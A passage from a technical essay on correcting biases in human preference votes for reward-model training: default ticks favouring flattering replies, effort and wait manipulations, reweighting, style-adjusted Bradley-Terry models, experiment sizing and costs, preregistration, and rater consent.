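The developer can also build the estimate into training by using only the votes in which raters changed the default. Suppose raters cast 100 votes under each default on the menu screen. They move the tick to the flattering reply in 40 votes when the plain one is the default, and to the plain reply in 35 when the flattering one is the default. If the developer discards the other 125 votes and trains on these 75, the flattering reply wins 53.3%, which equals the estimate for consistent raters. This works for each pair of replies separately, provided the coin that sets the default is fair. No published reward model seems to have used this method.

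Another version keeps all the votes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who judges some samples carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If η is the careful share and p is the chance that a careful annotator picks the flattering reply, then

chance of a vote for flattery = ηp + (1 − η)/2

Raters who keep a randomly placed tick produce votes that look like coin flips, so the same formula fits them. Setting η to 0.75 and the vote share to 52.5% gives p = 53.3% again. However, the formula is accurate only if η is correct for each kind of pair, and people probably keep the tick more often when the replies are close. Both versions also leave out the preferences of raters who keep the default.

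To train on the newly consistent raters, the developer would have to subtract votes, giving moved ticks a weight of +1 on the single-click screen and −1 on the menu screen. That leaves 45 − 40 = 5 votes for flattery and 50 − 35 = 15 against, so 25% favor flattery, which matches the instrument formula. But a negative weight trains the reward model to predict a vote badly, and on a pair with only one vote, nothing limits how bad the prediction can get. This method is therefore safe only after pooling many pairs.

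Other weighting schemes address different problems. Echenique and colleagues weight each vote using only how long the rater took, and prove that only one smooth weighting recovers the average strength of preference under their model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a way to remove a reward model's reliance on surface cues. The method measures how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on particular test sets, works backwards from the desired changes to a weight for each pair, and retrains the model. A developer could use pairs with considered ratings as the test set, though the method would then inherit any faults in those ratings.

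Discarding suspect labels is riskier. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports tests on data deliberately biased toward bold text and lists. An ordinary reward model preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. Removing the biased pairs only partly reduced the problem and substantially lowered performance on RewardBench.

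### Telling the reward model how each vote was collected

A third possibility is to keep every vote, record the conditions under which the rater gave it, and ask the model what the vote would have been under some chosen condition. Arena does something similar for style. Visitors prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so its default leaderboard has adjusted for this since May 2025. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses the same adjustment. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula to

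chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γz))

where z is the difference in style between the answers (length, headers, list items and bold text) and γ is how much style sways the votes. The ratings then compare models as if z were zero.

Statisticians use the same idea to account for home-field advantage in sport. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) lists time limits and presentation order among the conditions a model could include. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that such terms help separate an item's merit from the circumstances of the comparison.

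For defaults, however, this adjustment estimates something different from the consistent raters' preference. Let z be +1 when the flattering reply has the tick and −1 when the plain one does. The menu votes then give a reward difference of +0.11 at z = 0, close to the consistent raters' +0.13. But with the stronger default from earlier, where the votes were 40% and 90%, the estimate at z = 0 corresponds to 71% support, against 80% among consistent raters. The two differ because the extended formula assumes that a tick shifts the reward difference by the same amount for every rater, while Goldin and Reck's method assumes that it decides some raters' votes and has no effect on the others.

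Both replies in a pair have the same wait, so a term for waiting time alone cancels out when the model subtracts one score from the other. The model therefore has to learn how waiting changes the appeal of particular features. If raters choose the flattering reply 60% of the time after ten seconds and 40% after a minute, the reward for flattery falls by 0.81 between the two. The developer could then score every reply as if raters had waited a minute, though she would have to justify that choice. Scores for a wait of an hour would be guesses.

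Response time is an even less suitable setting to fix, because the rater chooses it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does use it as an extra input to a reward model. The paper proves that a model can't always adapt to a new type of rater from votes alone, but can from votes and response times together if people follow the drift-diffusion model. Like the other methods based on response times, this method recovers only what a person prefers when she answers.

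### Separate models for quick and slow votes

A developer who doesn't want to specify how waiting changes people's votes could train one reward model on quick votes and another on slow ones. Agan and colleagues did this with rushed film choices, but the closest precedent in RLHF is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of giving preferences, trained a reward function on each group's answers and compared it with the true reward function. They knew the true one because the task was a simple grid game in which a delivery vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

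In one experiment, some people were taught to compare clips by the points scored and others by how far each move fell short of the best available one. Ten people in each group labelled 50 pairs. Both kinds of teaching shifted people's answers in the intended direction. Reward functions learned from the group taught to judge moves led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's, while those from the group taught to count points did comparatively poorly. So answers can follow a designer's idea of good judgment more closely and still train a worse model.

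When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge moves in one game and tested them in another, the training no longer had a significant effect. The researchers suspect fatigue, and those participants did report more trouble focusing. Adding a thinking step to a rating screen could tire people in the same way.

Chatbot replies have no known true reward, so the developer needs a substitute. She could set aside some pairs of replies and have other people rate them with unlimited time, letting them check facts and settle contradictions in their own answers. If these raters only waited a minute, the comparison would favor the model trained on one-minute votes. For advice like the café plan, it would be better to include ratings from people who know how similar plans turned out.

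The quick-vote and slow-vote models should train on equal numbers of votes about the same pairs of responses. The developer should also repeatedly split the votes into random halves, ignoring timing, and train a model on each half. If the quick-vote and slow-vote models disagree no more than the models trained on random halves do, timing has made no detectable difference.

### A randomised experiment on a small share of ratings

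A small, careful set of labels can be useful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a series of open reward models, reports that a small model trained on 1.8% of a curated collection of 16 million pairs beat the previous best open model, which was almost nine times larger. People had labelled only a few per cent of the data, but their work accounted for most of the gain.

For the café question, the experiment could use pairs that give the same advice with and without an opening compliment. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite a reply to exaggerate a feature and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so that both replies carried any other traces of rewriting. The developer could then vary three things:

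- The tick starts on the complimentary reply, on the other reply or on neither.
- Voting against the tick takes one click or a menu. On screens without a tick, voting for either reply takes the same effort.
- Raters vote at once or after a minute with both replies in view.

These combine into 12 versions of the screen. A coin flip can decide where the tick goes for each pair, but each rater should have the same level of effort and the same wait throughout, since someone who has just answered with a single click may resent having to use the menu. Tan and colleagues also found that long waits for a chatbot's reply sometimes frustrated people or made them doubt its reliability, which is another reason to tell raters that the website imposes the wait.

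The instrument estimate largely determines how many votes the experiment needs. If s is the share of newly consistent raters who prefer flattery and m is the share of all raters whom the single click makes consistent, Goldin and Reck's formula for its variance is

[(1 − s)² × (V₀₀ + V₀₁) + s² × (V₁₀ + V₁₁)] / m²

Each V is the sampling variance of the vote share on one screen. Its first digit is 1 if the flattering reply has the tick, and its second is 1 if switching takes a single click. Because the formula divides by m², halving the group that the easier click affects roughly quadruples the votes required. The table assumes s = 25%, the usual menu votes of 40% and 65%, and a different rater for every vote. The costs use the Skywork team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per labelled pair.

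| Raters made consistent (m) | Standard error, 1,000 votes per screen | Votes for a standard error of 5 points, four screens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 points | 12,000 | $1,200–8,500 |
| 10% | 17 points | 48,000 | $4,800–34,000 |
| 5% | 35 points | 192,000 | $19,000–135,000 |
| 2% | 86 points | 1.2 million | $120,000–840,000 |

When m is very small, the estimate can also be biased, because a chance difference in taste between the groups dominates the result. A pilot should therefore measure m first. If m is below about 10%, the developer would do better to make switching as easy as possible and use the narrower range from the easy screen, which is calculated without dividing by m.

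Running the four screens in the table's top row with and without the wait takes about 24,000 votes, and covering the screens without a tick takes another 6,000. These 30,000 votes would cost $3,000 to $21,000 if each came from a different rater. Votes from the same person are not independent, so the experiment needs more votes if raters vote repeatedly. If each rater gives ten votes with a correlation of 0.1, it needs up to 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many.

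### What to fix in advance, and what would count against the method

The developer should register her plan before collecting votes, because otherwise she will have many chances to pick the result she likes. The plan should name the class of pairs, the number of votes, the people whose preferences the estimate is meant to describe, and the levels of effort and delay at which she will take the reward from the estimates. It should keep late answers and dropouts in the analysis and state how she will handle repeated votes from one person. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), which compares people's immediate preferences between AI replies with their preferences for self-discovery, had each participant judge ten pairs, so it tested each person's overall rate instead of treating every vote as separate evidence.

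Testing many features needs a correction for false positives too. If 20 features have no effect, on average one will pass the usual 5% significance test. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of formatting in a French chatbot arena, groups its tests into families and limits the expected share of false discoveries in each family to 5%. A developer could do the same when testing for the effects of flattery, length, lists and any other features she wants to adjust for.

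Several results would count against the method:

1. The extra effort changes the votes on screens without a tick, which means that the exclusion restriction has failed.
2. Ticking a reply lowers its share of the vote in some group of raters by more than chance would explain, which means that frame monotonicity has failed.
3. The single click makes fewer raters move the tick in one direction. If the click only frees people from the default, moves should become at least as common both ways.
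4. The corrected reward model predicts the held-out considered ratings no better than a model trained on ordinary votes that cost the same.
5. A model trained after shuffling the records of which vote came from which screen does just as well.

The last test matters because a training method can improve results for reasons unrelated to the signal it is given. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave their method random rankings of preference strength, it still beat their main baseline on held-out votes from the same dataset, but the gain did not carry over to a separate benchmark. The fourth result would be the most damaging, because it would suggest that removing the tick's influence does not bring the reward model closer to considered judgment.

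### Rater time, lost votes and consent

The Skywork team's annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. If half of 30,000 votes come after a one-minute wait, the waiting alone takes 250 hours. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for the Skywork project. At that rate, the experiment would take 10 to 15 weeks. It would also need far more annotators than Skywork used, because the effort and the wait vary between raters.

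Lost votes can be a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose 2% of raters shown a menu screen leave without voting, and nobody leaves on the other screens. The estimate of 25% for newly consistent raters could then be anywhere from about 20% to 30%, depending on how the missing raters would have voted. If 10% leave, the range is from below zero to 51%. This is a reason to begin with paid annotators, who have agreed to answer every question, and to treat results from ordinary users with more caution.

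Paid annotators can also consent more easily. An ethics board approved the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, and a company could seek a similar review. It could tell annotators that which option starts ticked is random and that screens differ in effort and waiting time, without saying which result it expects. Even this notice may affect the votes, because earlier studies cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that annotators sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their answers will shape a learning system. Every version of the screen should therefore carry the same notice.

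Ordinary users come to the chatbot for help, some of them with an illness or a debt, so they should be able to decline the experiment and still use the chatbot. The company should also leave urgent conversations out of the experiment. Declining is another source of lost votes, since people who agree to take part may be more patient than those who refuse. When the company trains the product, it should never count a default tick that the user left untouched as approval, because a user who closes the window hasn't chosen the flattering reply, even if it was already ticked.
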